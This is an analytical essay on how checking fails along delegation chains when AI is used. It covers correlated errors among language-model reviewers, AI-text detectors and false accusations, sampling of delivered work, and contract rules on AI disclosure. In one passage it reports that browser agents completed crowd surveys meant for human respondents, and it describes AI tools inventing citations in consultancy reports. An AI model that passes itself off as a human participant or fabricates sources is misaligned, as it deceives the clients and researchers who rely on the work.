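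People can check less when someone else is checking too. In an experiment reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants monitored an automated system for failures while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner who had the same job. Those with a partner who expected only the team's performance to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person.

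### Leaving the check to someone else

It can be rational to check less carefully when others could do the checking. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George*, give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. Every driver wants someone to report it but would rather not make the call, and if they all leave it to someone else, the signal stays broken. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of problem as a game and connected it with what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility also occurs in teams of AI agents.

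In the checking version of the game, *n* parties decide at the same time whether to check a piece of work. Checking costs a party *k*. If nobody checks, each party loses *L*, which is more than *k*, but a single check prevents the loss for everyone.

A party on its own would always check. With several parties, one solution is for a particular party to check every time while the rest rely on it, but they need some way to settle who that is. If they have none and all follow the same strategy, each must leave its decision partly to chance. A party will do this only if checking and skipping cost it the same on average. If *q* is the chance that any one party skips the check, then

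*k* = *L* × *q*ⁿ⁻¹

because skipping hurts only when the other *n* − 1 parties skip too. Solving for *q*, and then multiplying it by itself once for each party, gives the chance that nobody checks:

(*k*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

Suppose a check costs $200 and a missed fault would cost each party $1,000, so that *k*/*L* is 0.2.

| Parties | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
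| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |

Adding parties makes it less likely that anyone checks, because each party's effort falls by more than enough to offset the extra party. As the number of parties grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 20 percent.

Experiments only partly support this. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play the game once for money, in groups of three to about a hundred. Volunteering cost either half or four-fifths of the benefit. Most groups had more volunteers than the theory predicts. Every group of 15 or more had at least one, and the groups with none all had three members. At the lower cost, 67 percent of the groups of three had a volunteer, close to the 65 percent the formula gives.

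Large groups do well partly because some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues put the share of such people between 15 and 36 percent, depending on the cost of helping and on whether helpers got public credit. A large group will nearly always include one, but if one person in five is like this, a chain of three has about an even chance of having none. People also wait to see if someone else will act. Kopányi-Peuker describes a study in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 percent succeeded, two-thirds of them at the last moment.

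The parties in a delegation chain act in sequence, which solves the dilemma only if later parties can see whether earlier ones have checked. If they can, the last party will check whenever nobody else has, since $200 is less than $1,000. The earlier parties can then safely leave the check to the last one, and the work will always be checked. But a newspaper receiving a finished supplement usually can't see whether anyone has read it critically, so acting later gives it no new information.

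The chain can do worse than the game because its members may misjudge how likely the others are to check, which players in the game know. Suppose a newspaper is 90 percent sure that its syndicate has already edited a supplement. Its expected loss from skipping the check is then only $100, so it prints the supplement unread. If the syndicate reasons the same way about its freelancer, nobody checks. The two law firms in *Lacey v. State Farm* made a similar mistake about each other.

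The work of checking and the loss each party risks also differ along a chain. Buscaglia could have checked with less work than anyone else, because he knew which parts had come from AI, while an editor at the Sun-Times would have had to go through the whole supplement. A party will never check if checking would be a greater burden than the loss it risks, even if it is the only one that could check. Real checks also miss faults, so a second check may be worth doing even after the first.

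### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The formula for several checks assumed that each layer has the same chance of catching any fault, whatever the others missed. Suppose instead that half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and that each reviewer catches 90 percent of the easy ones but only 10 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches half of all faults on average, but after three reviews 36.5 percent of the faults remain instead of 12.5 percent, and nearly all of them are hard.

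Checking can be weaker when a writer and a reviewer use the same AI model. If the model produced a false statement because it was plausible, it may well fail to flag that statement when checking the text. If the reviewer doesn't mention using AI, the client will think she has paid for an independent opinion.

A different model is not a fully independent reviewer either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In another set, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

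Adding more models does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. To measure how much independent information the panel provided, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*φ*)

where *m* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 91 percent of the time. These were hard questions on which people often disagree too, and developers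 have since released stronger models, so the accuracy figures should not be taken as current.

Models show the same pattern on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude models also made some of the same mistakes with confidence, although its sample was only 46 questions.

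It would be natural to respond by choosing a reviewer that uses a different company's model, but this may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, that rate is

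*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to 8.8 percent, and with a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the 8.8 percent to 7.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 and halving each checker's error rate lowers it to 3.7 percent.

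Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they tested 15 models. Some of their checkers were simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. When they used the models' written answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The models were judging fixed claims, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written.

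### When extra layers help

Layers of checking work best when reviewers look for different things. Suppose a translated medical leaflet has equal numbers of medical, linguistic and layout faults, and three specialists each catch 90 percent of the faults in their own field and none of the others. Each specialist finds only 30 percent of all faults, but together they miss only 10 percent. Three general reviewers who each found a random 30 percent would miss about 34 percent. A contractor who sends work to specialists therefore adds something the client could not easily get from one good reader. This gain disappears if all three specialists paste the leaflet into the same chatbot without disclosing it.

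Reviewers can also do better by working together. To study why pairs detect more errors than individuals, Terashima, Suzuki and Morikawa had students proofread a text either alone or in pairs who discussed the errors they found. In Cymek's experiment, by contrast, each partner could leave the monitoring to the other.

AI reviewers with overlapping errors are still useful if someone checks where they disagree. In the Colombian study, at least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, even though the majority was often wrong. A lawyer who checked every question on which the models disagreed would therefore have had a chance to correct nearly all of the majority's mistakes. This could take a lot of work, and it would miss any question on which every model chose the same wrong answer.

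After Heat Index, Lim told 404 Media that Chicago Public Media was changing its policy to require its own editors to oversee such inserts. This adds a layer of checking and, unlike the old arrangement, makes it clear whose job the check is. But the editors will have to keep reading closely even after years of inserts with nothing wrong in them.

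## Detecting AI use and testing delivered work

A client inspecting delivered work may want to know whether anyone used AI to produce it, or whether the work is sound. These are separate questions. A carefully checked AI translation may be better than a tired translator's, and the Heat Index reading list would have been just as useless if Buscaglia had invented the books himself. If the client cares only about quality, knowing whether AI was used mainly helps her decide which faults to look for.

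### AI use in crowd work

Some of the best measurements of AI use come from crowd work, in which clients pay many people small sums online for short tasks such as labelling pictures or answering surveys. The client often controls the web page where workers do the task and can record what they type and paste.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform a dollar each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They received 46 usable summaries from 44 workers. General-purpose detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on summaries people had written for an earlier study. It was 99 percent accurate in tests.

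The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries as more than 50 percent likely to have come from AI, and 15 as more than 98 percent likely, so the researchers estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the summaries involved AI. They checked this against the keystroke records. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it labelled ten as AI, which suggests that those workers had pasted from a chatbot. The sample was small, and other tasks may have had lower rates because summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot.

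In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested ways of reducing AI use by giving the same task to 720 people on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Without restrictions, an estimated 27.6 percent used AI. Asking people directly not to use it, and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying, reduced this to 15.9 percent. A vaguer request to use their own words had little effect.

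A drawback of the direct request was that even the summaries the classifier labelled as human kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Summaries labelled as AI kept more key terms than human ones, 40 percent against 31 percent, but were much more like one another. A client who wanted a good summary might have preferred the AI versions, but a researcher studying how people summarise could not have used them.

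The rate of AI use also depends heavily on where the client finds workers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They counted participants as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or if their copying and pasting fitted the pattern of using a chatbot. They suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk, but had no independent way to confirm these cases.

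When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to about 30 percent. But 29 percent of responses were now poor in other ways, such as answering "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. On Prolific, suspected use was 8 percent without a request to avoid AI and zero with one, but with only 50 people in each group, the difference could have been chance.

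Asking people afterwards whether they used AI finds only some of those who did. In the 2023 follow-up, 31 workers had given themselves away by finishing implausibly fast or by pasting text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using AI. AI agents disclosed AI use more often. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three agents that can operate a web browser to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude refused whenever the survey asked for human answers only. Claude and a third agent, Perplexity, completed 63 surveys between them and reported using AI in 61. These were early products at their default settings, but a client loses little by asking, since an agent might answer honestly.

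### How well detectors and people recognise AI text

An AI-text detector scores a piece of writing and flags it as AI if the score is above a chosen threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

The best detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, when OpenAI's tool recognised only 26 percent of AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020, and on AI versions of them. The commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer. GPTZero and Originality.ai, also commercial, did less well and were unsuitable for passages under 50 words. The fourth detector,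 which was open-source, had a false-positive rate as high as 78 percent, according to BFI's summary of the research, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Each detector missed at most two of 297 AI passages written from simple instructions, but they missed between 10 and 18 percent of a harder set. A perfect score on the human passages does not rule out false positives, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human writing would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 495.

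Traynor and co-authors are much less impressed. In a paper described by the University of Florida (2026), they call commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". The disagreement is probably partly about which conditions a detector should handle. A tool that works on ordinary AI text may be good enough to estimate how common AI use is, but not to decide whether one person broke a rule.

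There is also no agreed line between human and AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a 2026 conference paper, found that commercial detectors often flag text written with AI help as well as text written entirely by AI. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram had high false-positive rates under some definitions of AI text. A client who allows AI for polishing but not for drafting therefore can't enforce that rule with a detector score alone.

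People are worse than the best software at spotting AI text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), five admissions officers at an American master's programme judged whether essays were AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, they would have picked the AI one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The study used GPTZero, an AI detector, to determine which essays were AI-written, so some of the officers' apparent mistakes may have been GPTZero's.

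Clients' rules of thumb can also mislead them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users were, if anything, slower. Their median time was about ten minutes, against six for everyone else. Very fast work may well be careless, and clients can reject it for that without deciding whether AI was involved.

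### How often an accusation is right

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text. A flagged piece may still be human-written, and the chance of that depends on the base rate, which is how common AI use was to begin with. The table shows the results when a client screens 2,000 pieces of work.

| Share of work made with AI | AI pieces flagged | Human pieces flagged | Accusations that are right |
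|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 540 of 600 | 70 of 1,400 | 89% |
| 5% | 90 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 49% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows. In the second, there are so many human pieces that 5 percent of them outnumber the AI pieces it catches. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of AI text caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of accusations that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

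At the rates Xu and Malkin estimated, a flag from this detector would be right 99 percent of the time on Mechanical Turk but only 61 percent on Prolific. A client who has chosen honest contractors therefore has more reason to doubt a flag than one who hires without screening.

A lower false-positive rate makes a detector's results much more reliable. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what share of human writers it is willing to accuse wrongly, then set the detector's threshold to stay below that. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the detector in the example would wrongly flag about ten of the 1,900 human pieces instead of 95. If it still caught 90 percent of the AI pieces, 90 percent of the pieces it flagged would be AI-written, even at the lower base rate. In their tests, only Pangram could meet this limit without missing much more AI text.

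Requiring two detectors to agree can have a similar effect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when any flag was almost certainly wrong. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. AI models reviewing facts, by contrast, tend to share mistakes. If two detectors each had a 5 percent false-positive rate and their false positives were independent, both would flag only about five of the 1,900 human pieces. If each caught 90 of the 100 AI pieces, both would catch at least 80, so at least 94 percent of the pieces flagged by both would be AI-generated. Other pairs of detectors may share more errors.

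### Sanctions and false accusations

Even a small error rate adds up for someone who is screened often. If a freelancer writes 100 articles a year without AI and her client's detector has a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, she has a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. At 5 percent, she is almost certain to get one. A client who ends contracts after a single flag will eventually dismiss many honest people.

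Wrong accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. In the earlier example, a freelancer stood to lose $2,000 if her client discovered that she had hidden her AI use. If the client imposed that loss on everyone flagged by a detector with a 5 percent false-positive rate, an honest freelancer would lose an average of $100 per job. The threat would still discourage freelancers from using AI, because doing so would raise their chance of being flagged from 5 to 90 percent. But honest freelancers would have reason to charge more or find another client.

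Gizmodo's *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway* describes a freelance writer, Mark, whose client of three years told him that an article had scored 95 percent for likely AI use. Mark sent his timestamped draft, but the relationship collapsed and he lost 90 percent of his income. According to the Authors Guild, some authors have changed their style to avoid sounding like AI, so detectors can affect even writers they never flag.

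NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) reports that Turnitin, whose AI detector many schools use, warns against making a score the "sole basis" for acting against a student. Many clients have even weaker evidence. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, only five of the 44 researchers who noticed AI use had used a detector, but 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment.

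NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, checked for AI use more carefully. One of its tracks required people to write their papers substantially themselves, with AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers ran the detector Pangram on the 969 submissions and found that the result depended heavily on passage length. Pangram flagged at least nine-tenths of the passages in 42.7 percent of papers when it assessed 250 to 350 words at a time, but in only 12.7 percent when it assessed about 100 words at a time. The organisers chose the shorter passages, accepting that they would miss more AI text.

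The organisers then rejected 178 papers. For another 123, they let authors provide evidence, which had to include a version from before they used AI and an explanation of how they had checked the AI's edits. The organisers also applied a lower threshold to papers whose authors had denied using AI or had not answered the question, and rejected 22 on that basis. This penalises concealment more heavily than use. The weakness is that the 178 rejections carried no ordinary right of appeal, even though some authors might have been able to produce the same evidence.

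A detector also cannot identify who in a delegation chain used the AI. A flagged report may have passed through a contractor who knew no more about its origin than the client did. It therefore makes sense to treat the flag as a reason to ask for drafts and the names of everyone who worked on the report. If the drafts don't settle the matter, the client can still refuse to pay for faults she can demonstrate in the work.

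### Checking a sample

Testing the work itself avoids accusing anyone of using AI. When a full test would take too long, the client can check a random sample. Suppose nine of the 27 citations in a legal brief are wrong, as in *Lacey v. State Farm*. The chance that three citations picked at random are all sound is

18/27 × 17/26 × 16/25 = 0.28

so checking three finds at least one fault 72 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of finding a fault for larger samples and for briefs with fewer faults.

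| Citations checked | Nine of 27 wrong | Two of 27 wrong | One of 27 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | 72% | 21% | 11% |
| 5 | 89% | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | over 99% | 61% | 37% |

Checking a small sample usually exposes work that is bad throughout, but is likely to miss an isolated fault. If only one of the 27 citations is wrong, the client would have to check 25 of them to have a 90 percent chance of finding it.

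How thoroughly she checks each citation also matters. If two of the nine bad citations were to invented cases, searching for ten case names would expose at least one of them 61 percent of the time, whereas reading three decisions properly would find some fault 72 percent of the time. The best approach is to search for every name, which is quick, and read a random few of the decisions.

In large jobs, the number of items a client needs to check hardly grows with the amount of work. If she checks 60 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the labels are wrong, whether the contractor delivered 5,000 or 500,000. She should choose the sample only after delivery, so that the contractor can't know which labels she will check.

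Knowing that AI was involved makes sampling more efficient. Suppose 15 of the 27 citations came from an AI-assisted outline and all nine errors were among them. A client who knew this could draw her three checks from those 15 and would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error, instead of 72 percent. Undisclosed AI use therefore makes checking harder even for a client who doesn't object to AI.

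A sample can also show that the work is unreliable without finding all its faults. A client who checks three citations and finds one wrong may still have eight wrong ones left. The client should then check everything or send the brief back. The lawyers in *Lacey* instead corrected only the errors that had been found and filed the rest.

### When a sample is not enough

Citations suit sampling because they are separate items, each is right or wrong, and looking one up takes far less time than writing the brief. Analysis and judgement have none of these advantages. Suppose a market report forecasts sales growth of 12 percent. The client can check the arithmetic and the quoted figures, but the forecast may rest on a poor choice of comparison markets. Reading a random tenth of the report probably won't reveal this, since every paragraph may be sensible given that choice. To check that choice,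 she needs someone to study the market again, which can cost as much as the report did. Even then, two competent analysts may disagree without either being careless.

A long argument that someone produces with AI in minutes can take another person hours to assess. The NeurIPS organisers argued for this reason that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" onto reviewers.

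People naturally judge an analysis by the parts that are easy to check, such as its citations. A fake citation is good evidence that nobody took care with the argument either. But as AI tools invent fewer sources, correct citations become weaker evidence that a person thought the argument through.

A client who buys similar work repeatedly can check a sample of whole jobs instead of parts of one. If a contractor delivers 200 market reports a year, having another analyst redo ten of them adds about 5 percent to the cost. If one report in five is badly flawed and the second analyst can recognise the flaws, ten checks have an 89 percent chance of exposing at least one bad report. Finding one can justify replacing the contractor, but any flaws in the reports that nobody redid remain undetected. A client with only one report can't sample this way, and may do better to ask the analyst why they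 chose those markets and what would have changed the forecast.

### Reviewing fluent work

Good writing can mislead human reviewers. Even the special master in *Lacey*, an experienced judge, found the faults only when he looked up the cases.

The drone survey also shows that polished answers can hide careless work. Two reviewers rated the written answers of suspected AI users as more polished and detailed than other people's, but only 67 percent of the suspected users correctly answered a simple question about what they had just read, compared with 91 percent of the rest. Current chatbots could answer that question, so Xu and Malkin think these people may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without paying attention. Most of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, where work was poor in other ways too, so AI use may not be the cause of their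 wrong answers. The result is still useful to clients because a single question with a known answer exposed the carelessness.

Reviewers can also mark sound work down because they suspect AI. The admissions officers studied by Isley and colleagues gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality. Marks did not clearly differ between essays that GPTZero had classified as AI-written and those it had not. A client who wants a fair judgement of quality should therefore ask for it before mentioning AI, or have different reviewers assess quality and AI use.

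## Contract rules on disclosing and approving AI use

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on the welfare system, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about $290,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press that he suspected AI had invented the book, which did not exist. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes other fabrications, including studies attributed to real experts and a quotation from a federal court judgment.

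The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August. A revised version appeared on the department's website in early October. It omitted the invented material and included a new statement that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. Readers learned about the AI more than two months after publication, and only because an outsider had found the errors. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought Deloitte should refund the whole fee.

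In November 2025 the Independent, a Canadian news outlet, found similar faults in a 526-page health care report that Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million to write. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), Deloitte's report cited papers that did not exist and credited real researchers with work they had never done.

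Deloitte said the corrections to its Australian report did not affect the findings or recommendations. It also stood by the recommendations in its Canadian report and said that AI had only supported "a small number of research citations". A recommendation can be sound even if a footnote is false, but the Independent found that the Canadian report had drawn conclusions about cost-effectiveness from invented papers, and those conclusions need other support. False references also make it harder for a client to judge a report without repeating the research.

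The Canadian statement also shows why a disclosure rule needs careful wording. Deloitte said that AI "was not used to write the report", so a client who had asked only whether AI wrote the report could have received a truthful "no" without learning whether AI was used for the citations.

### How a disclosure duty reaches a subcontractor

Each government had a contract with Deloitte and could have included questions about AI in it. A client has no contract with firms further down the chain, so she generally can't hold a subcontractor to a promise it never made to her. The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, a term that the firm she hired (the prime contractor) must also impose on its subcontractors. To reach firms below them, the clause must require each subcontractor to pass it on too.

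Suppose a department hires a consultancy, which hires a research firm, which hires a freelancer. For the freelancer to owe a duty to report AI use, the consultancy must put the duty into its contract with the research firm, and the research firm must put it into its contract with her. If she then uses AI, she has to tell the research firm, which has to tell the consultancy, which has to tell the department. That makes five steps. If each has a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that the department hears about the AI is

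0.9⁵ = 0.59

If the contracts let the freelancer report directly to the department, only three steps remain and the chance rises to 73 percent. Direct reporting also bypasses two firms that might lose money by passing on the news. The firms may resist it for that reason, or because they don't want their client and supplier dealing with each other.

The department could instead make the consultancy responsible for everyone below it, without specifying the wording of the subcontracts. This is simpler and gives the department someone to pursue, but the freelancer may never hear about the rule and so may see no need to report anything.

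### Approval in Australia

The Australian government published model contract clauses on AI on March 17, 2025, four months before the Deloitte report. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), from the government's legal service, gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to prepare presentations and reports. The clauses are optional, so they bind a contractor only if an agency puts them into the contract.

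The law firm Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses* explains the four clauses that apply to sellers of services. The seller must get the agency's written approval before using an AI system to provide the goods or services. This requirement is broad enough to cover a consultant's background research or a programmer's coding assistant. An agency can approve a system once for many purposes or approve each use separately. The agency learns much more by approving each use, but doing so could delay work on a large project.

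The seller must also check that the AI system's outputs are accurate and reliable. Mallesons doubts that any checking process can guarantee this and suggests it is more realistic for the seller to promise to check what it delivers. That promise is also easier to enforce, because the client can test the delivered work but usually can't test the seller's AI.

The seller must keep records of which AI systems it used, how it used them, what data they handled and which other systems they interacted with. These records would also help the client decide which parts of the work to check first. But Mallesons points out that the seller must hand over the records only while it is still using AI to deliver the service. In a case like Deloitte's, where the errors came to light after publication, that duty could already have ended. An agency that wants access to the records after delivery should extend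 the duty for a fixed period, such as the time it has to claim a refund.

The remaining clause bans any AI system that the agency lists, such as the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The seller must make sure that nobody in the supply chain uses a banned system for the work, including firms it deals with only indirectly. Mallesons doesn't describe the requirements for approval or records as extending to the rest of the supply chain in this way. The clauses therefore explicitly cover a subcontractor who uses a banned system, but are less clear about one who uses a permitted system without telling anyone.

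Australian agencies also buy services from panels of suppliers approved in advance. An email from the Department of Finance, released under freedom-of-information law, describes new templates for two of these panels. An agency asking for quotes now chooses whether to consent to the use of AI. If it consents, the supplier must explain which systems it proposes to use, how and to what extent, and how it will handle data. The supplier may then use only approved systems, and must check their outputs and keep detailed records. If the agency does not consent, the template includes a reminder that the supplier can't use AI.

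Asking every supplier the question is an improvement, because suppliers can no longer say that the client never raised the subject. The no-consent option is weaker, because under the email's terms suppliers must keep records of AI use only when the agency has consented to it. An agency that refuses AI therefore has no AI records to inspect, and a contractor who breaks the ban has good reason to stay silent. Such an agency could still ask for drafts and research notes. The government's plan for AI in the public service, published in November 2025, also covers what agencies should expect of outside suppliers that use AI.

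### Questions in Britain

Britain relies on voluntary questions about AI use. *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement note for central government, contains three sample questions that a department may ask companies bidding for a contract. Two are about whether a company used AI to write its bid, and the third is about whether AI forms part of the products or services it intends to provide. Under the note, departments should use these questions for information only and should not score the answers.

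Bidders probably answer more honestly when the answers are unscored, since saying yes doesn't lose them marks. The note compares AI-written bids to those prepared by a hired bid writer and doesn't treat them as improper. It suggests extra checks, such as site visits or presentations, to confirm that the company can do what it has promised.

The drawback is that a company answers before it has won the contract, and often before it has chosen its subcontractors. Its answer is a statement of intent, and the sample question does not require the company to update it. The note also does not mention subcontractors. A department that wants to know what happened during the work would have to ask again on delivery, or make the answer a contract term that the company must keep current.

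### The American clause

Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers US federal agencies' purchases of AI. It exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice, but encourages agencies to consider asking for disclosure where they would not expect a contractor to use AI.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to go further with a new contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, required contractors to "disclose all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of winning the work and to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI provider. It also made contractors responsible for every provider's compliance, whether or not the provider was a subcontractor.

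It was unclear which contracts this covered, because the draft applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the term. An analysis on JD Supra (2026) read it as including AI that a contractor used while doing the work. A consultancy writing a report would then have had to list its chatbots, whereas on a narrower reading the clause would not have been in its contract at all.

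The draft also set no particular penalty for failing to disclose an AI system, which is odd because it set consequences for other problems. It let the government suspend a system over performance problems, and it made contractors pay for removing a system if they lost the contract for breaking rules on political bias.

GSA published a much narrower version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revised clause applied only where a large language model would process government data. It exempted models built into common commercial products, such as word processors, and models "incidental" to the main purpose of the purchase. "Incidental" was another term the draft left undefined.

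The June version also replaced the contractor's general responsibility for AI providers with separate flow-down clauses for four roles: training the model, running it on the supplier's computers, adapting it to a particular use, and delivering the finished product to the government. A prime contractor had to work out which supplier filled which role, and one supplier could fill several.

Contractors still had to disclose their language models by the date set in the contract or, if there was none, within 120 days after work began, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). Many consulting jobs would be over within 120 days.

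GSA issued the final text at the end of September 2026 and narrowed the clause again. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause applies only when the government is buying AI. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI tools that the government neither receives nor accesses, unless the official in charge of the contract decides otherwise. The final text also drops the four roles and requires the contractor to pass the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data.

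*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that "subcontractor" includes a firm supplying another subcontractor, so the clause can apply more than one level below the main contractor. A contractor must use its best efforts to vet these firms and must report a material violation within 72 hours. It can use its flow-down clauses, vetting records and signed attestations from subcontractors to show that it has complied.

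As of December 2026, the clause is in force, but GSA has not yet put it through formal rulemaking. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the rulemaking as yet to come. GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that covers a whole category of contracts. Such a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Officials could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts.

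### Arguments over the American clause

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of them hostile. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes the data company Palantir, which sells software that can run other companies' models. Palantir called it irrational to hold such a seller responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of government contractors said its members could neither guarantee that a model was politically neutral nor stop an AI provider's staff from reading data.

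Nvidia, the chipmaker, objected from the supplier end of the chain. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and never learn who uses them. These developers would have no contract to sign and no government data to protect, so a strict flow-down rule would in effect keep their models out of government work. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* makes a similar point about commercial providers, which may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

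A flow-down clause also relies on each buyer having the bargaining power to dictate terms to its supplier, but a small consultancy with a standard chatbot subscription accepts whatever terms the AI company offers. In March, Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) warned in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* that AI vendors might be unwilling or unable to change their standard terms, which could shut out smaller contractors. The final clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, but a contractor's agreement with the government can't by itself change what an AI company has promised the contractor.

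These objections are strong against making contractors guarantee how a model behaves, but much weaker against requiring disclosure. Palantir may have no control over another company's model, but it knows which models it offers. A consultancy can't see how a chatbot works, but it can ask its staff and subcontractors whether they used one. Disclosure becomes difficult only when the contractor itself lacks the information, for example when an AI provider changes the model behind its product without announcing it.

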